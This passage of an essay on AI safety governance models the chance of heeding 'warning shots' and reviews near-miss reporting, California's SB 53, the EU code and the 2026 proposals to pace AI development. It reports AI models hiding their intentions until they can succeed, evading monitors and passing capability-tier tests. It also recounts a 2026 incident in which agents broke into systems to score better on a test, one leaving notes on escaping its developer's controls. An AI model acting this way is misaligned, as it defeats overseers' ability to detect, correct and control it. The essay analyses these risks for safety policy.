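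The formula assumes that the danger stays constant, but more capable models can do more damage. If *c* starts at 0.05 and doubles every year while *w* stays at 0.5, the chance of a timely warning drops from 82% to about 44%. Warnings may become more common too. If both rates double every year, the chance is

*w* / (*w* + 2^*T* × *c*) × e^(−*c*(2^*T* − 1) / ln 2)

which comes to about 58%. Warnings are still ten times as common as catastrophes, but by the end of the two-year response the danger is four times as high as when the warning came.

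| Change to the first example | Chance of a timely warning |
|---|---|
| No change | 82% |
| Response takes three months | 90% |
| Danger doubles every year | 44% |
| Danger and warnings both double every year | 58% |
| Both double, and the response takes three months | 88% |
| Company ignores half of all warnings, at random | 75% |
| Even chance that the company ignores every warning | 41% |
| Four such companies, each acting on any warning | 61% |

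A fast response matters much more when the danger is growing. Cutting the response time from two years to three months adds 8 percentage points when both rates are constant and 30 when both are doubling. Plans drawn up in advance are therefore valuable even if executives won't pay to carry them out yet. Microsoft's security staff, for example, already had a textbook and a trial run when Gates sent his memo in 2002.

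It also matters whether a company ignores warnings at random or for a lasting reason. If it misses half of them by chance, it will probably heed a later one, so its chance of acting before an irreversible failure falls only to 75%. If there is a 50% probability that its leaders would dismiss every warning, more warnings don't help, and the company's chance of acting in time halves.

The same calculation applies to an AI system that hides its intentions. If there is a 50% chance that dangerous models will behave well until they are able to succeed, and so give no warning, the answer is again 41%. Someone who averaged the two cases by assuming half as many warnings would get 75% and be far too confident.

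With four companies, warnings and catastrophes both become four times as common. A warning is just as likely to come first, but a catastrophe is more likely to happen at one of the companies while they are still responding. The 61% also depends on the assumption that every company acts on its rivals' failures, although OpenAI took eleven months to introduce parental controls after a family sued Character.AI.

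The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out companies that act before they get any warning. But it also assumes that the response works, which is too optimistic because companies have tended to fix only the kind of harm that embarrassed them.

### Whether smaller failures will come first

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says early writers on AI safety often assumed that AI would go from seeming fine to being out of control without publicly misbehaving first. It argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI abilities are uneven, so a model may be good enough at hacking to cause trouble before it is good enough at everything else to succeed.

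The incidents of 2026 support this. METR has counted dozens of cases in which agents misbehaved, and none was a catastrophe. But those cases came from models that were reckless or bad at concealment, and developers can only count the misbehaviour they catch. Alexander expects a real superintelligence to understand that warnings provoke a response and to avoid giving any. So visible incidents could become rarer because models are safer or because they are better at hiding their misbehaviour.

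The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework covers models stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that they are evading human control. Such a model might therefore pass the tests meant to show whether it belongs in that tier. OpenAI assumes that a model has crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, but this helps only if staff have a reason to become suspicious.

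### Whether anyone will heed them

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) used a 1968 experiment to explain inaction. The psychologists Latané and Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

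In Yudkowsky's reading, everyone looks calm while checking how others are reacting. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that no such signal would announce the approach of artificial general intelligence, and that people who planned to wait for one before starting safety work had no real plan.

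The July break-in served partly as a warning. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shakeel Hashim, an editor quoted by Alexander, thought the letter's main purpose was to show each company that others might also be willing to stop.

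In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) was sceptical that governments would respond well to a warning. He had advised people to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as practice for AI. He argued that if the world couldn't agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after a pandemic had killed millions, it would hardly manage the more difficult job of restraining a profitable industry. He wrote that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" despite a lot of effort.

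Commenters objected that COVID-19 was only one case. Governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they had prepared for the Y2K computer bug before it did any harm. One commenter suggested that the leading AI companies might slow down after a warning even if governments did nothing. This is closer to what happened in 2026 than Soares's prediction, though his prediction was mainly about governments. Another commenter mentioned a prediction market with a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The July break-in seems to have been such an event.

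Part of the difficulty is that people have to agree that something was a warning. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. The economist Tyler Cowen took the mild outcome of the July incident as somewhat reassuring. Alexander replied that a mild first cough doesn't make cancer less serious. That argument works for cancer because there is other evidence of how bad the disease can get, but people disagree about how bad AI can get.

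In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that even catching an AI system trying to escape would persuade its developers to stop using it. He argued that a single incident would leave room for innocent explanations, the model would be very useful, and rivals would be moving quickly with similar ones. A commenter in *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, is more hopeful and argues that catching a model unmistakably subverting its security would be warning enough, though milder incidents wouldn't be.

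The response in 2026 fell between these two views. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the break-in and paused some training, but it released its next major model less than two months later. The evidence was also ambiguous. Reuters' sources said one agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's controls, but the agents seem to have broken in to get a better score on a test, not to gain power. Shlegeris warned against reading too much into the incident, because OpenAI may not have given some of the models any training in good behaviour. Developers slowed down more than his 2024 argument would suggest, but he was right that they would find reasons to carry on.

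### Thresholds and safety cases

Capability thresholds are meant to let companies act on a test result instead of waiting for a failure. But management at Anthropic and OpenAI still decides how to respond to the result, and only at OpenAI can the board reverse that decision. Either company can also rewrite its thresholds.

A safety case demands more, because the company has to argue that the system is safe instead of waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. Two years before the first break-in by OpenAI's models, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

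OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training contain a stronger check than anything in its earlier policies. Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, that someone from a different team must write a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

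Individual vetoes make a large difference if the reviewers think independently. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. A majority vote would stop the run half the time, while individual vetoes would stop it 87.5% of the time. Individual vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a safe run 10% of the time, individual vetoes would stop 27% of safe runs and a majority vote about 3%. Those extra false alarms may be worth accepting to avoid a mistake nobody could undo. The gain shrinks if the reviewers rely on the same evidence or fear the same boss.

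Bu reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. The board's safety committee would get access to the safety cases, but that access would not give it a veto. A chief executive who disliked a veto could try to replace the person who issued it or change the guidelines.

A safety team with a veto also needs evidence to justify using it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies' safety claims may be premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on tests of behaviour may only mean that training has taught the model to pass them. An aircraft engineer can cite decades of data on metal fatigue, but an AI safety case may have to rely mostly on judgement, so it matters a lot whether people outside the training team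 can see the evidence.

### Learning from near misses as aviation does

Airlines have found a way to learn from failures that were narrowly avoided. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally won't punish someone for an accidental violation if they reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

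The system itself began after a disaster. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after making the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no arrangement for warning pilots at other airlines.

If OpenAI had shared its warning signs from May and June 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta might have checked their own hacking tests. In the formula, shared reports raise *w* without raising *c*, because each company learns from near misses it would not otherwise have heard about.

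OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) calls for common incident-reporting protocols. Copying aviation would also require an organisation with no stake in the companies' sales and a promise not to punish people who report honest mistakes. Some staff may doubt such a promise from an employer after OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute over handling sensitive information.

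People in aviation also broadly agree on how close is too close, while AI companies have no such agreement for their hacking tests. And NASA can only alert the regulator, which has the power to ground an airline. An AI reporting system with no regulator behind it would leave the companies free to ignore what they learned.

### Legal duties in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report certain incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the dilemma behind the law. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them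 disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

The law is better at collecting evidence of harm than evidence of near misses. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue at length about whether a hacking test is designed to bring out that behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

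SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It would probably not cover a researcher who shared information with an outside evaluator such as METR, the subject of part of the October dispute at OpenAI.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, which works alongside its AI Act, commit to assessing the most serious risks and reporting serious incidents, some within days. The code is weakest on work that never leaves the laboratory, and the intruder at Hugging Face was an internal model. OpenAI's framework applies its main risk process to models it has released. It applies that process to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from evading oversight.

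These regimes give outsiders different powers over a company that wants to go ahead. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a trivial sum for a leading AI company, but the law gives no official a general veto over training or release. The European Commission can overrule management by requiring a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, though mostly after the model is on sale.

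Legislators passed both laws without an AI catastrophe to prompt them, so the laws count as early action. But they mostly help a safety team get information and the company's attention. The company's managers still decide whether to stop a training run.

### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he set out principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

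Under his plan, companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and stop if safety fell too far behind capability.

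The plan would let people outside the company overrule a chief executive before anything had gone wrong, a power that safety staff at AI companies have never had. Congress hasn't passed it, so for now Anthropic is following parts of it voluntarily.

Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models during its first 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei had recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh reports that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

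Amodei said no incident prompted the training delay. If so, it is one of the more expensive precautions an AI company has taken without a specific failure. But Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its models between July and September, and Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing reinforcement learning after that summer's incidents. Those incidents probably influenced the delay, even if no new one prompted it.

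Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

The July break-in gives a rough idea of how much time a company needs to discover and investigate a failure. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its models were responsible and another 37 to publish a technical report. A company that had a similar failure on the day it finished training a model might discover it within a 14-day wait but would probably still be investigating when the wait ended, whereas a 60-day wait would cover both.

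Nobody outside Anthropic can hold it to these measures. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, and the managers who adopted it could end it. They could also extend it, as Amodei has said they may.

The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. They want the companies to agree on the limits and require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such an agreement would address the fear of falling behind that made Anthropic drop its promise to pause. But a company could leave a voluntary agreement whenever it thought a rival was cheating, and competitors who agree to hold back their products may face antitrust lawsuits.

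Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had let in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results. The arrangement makes it harder to hide a problem, but it doesn't give the assessors the right to stop a model.

### Who should be able to say no

The writer Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, makes the same objection about OpenAI. He thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make.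 Some users had promised to switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI's weaker rivals had even more reason to rush.

The objection is strongest for irreversible harms, because the company would bear only a small part of the damage. Lawsuits help with ordinary harms, but a court can't make a bankrupt company pay for a pandemic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with new safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability alone isn't enough.

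Competition also limits what one company's safety team can achieve. Alexander guesses that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, since its researchers and computing power would probably go to its rivals. If he is right, a veto at OpenAI protects people from OpenAI's models but does little about other companies' models. A regulator could apply the same rule to all American companies, though it would still need some agreement with China.

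Governments, like companies, may wait for a disaster before they act, however, and may lose interest afterwards, as the US government did when it disbanded the board that had investigated Microsoft. An official with a veto also needs people inside the company who will describe problems accurately, so outside control can't replace a protected safety team.

It may be safer to require more than one party to agree before a company goes ahead, but let any one of them call a temporary halt. A company that pauses a safe training run for 60 days loses that time and perhaps its lead, but if it continues an unsafe one, it may never get the chance to correct the decision. Safety staff, outside evaluators and a regulator could each have the right to pause the work, but the research executive who wants the model finished shouldn't be able to restart it alone.
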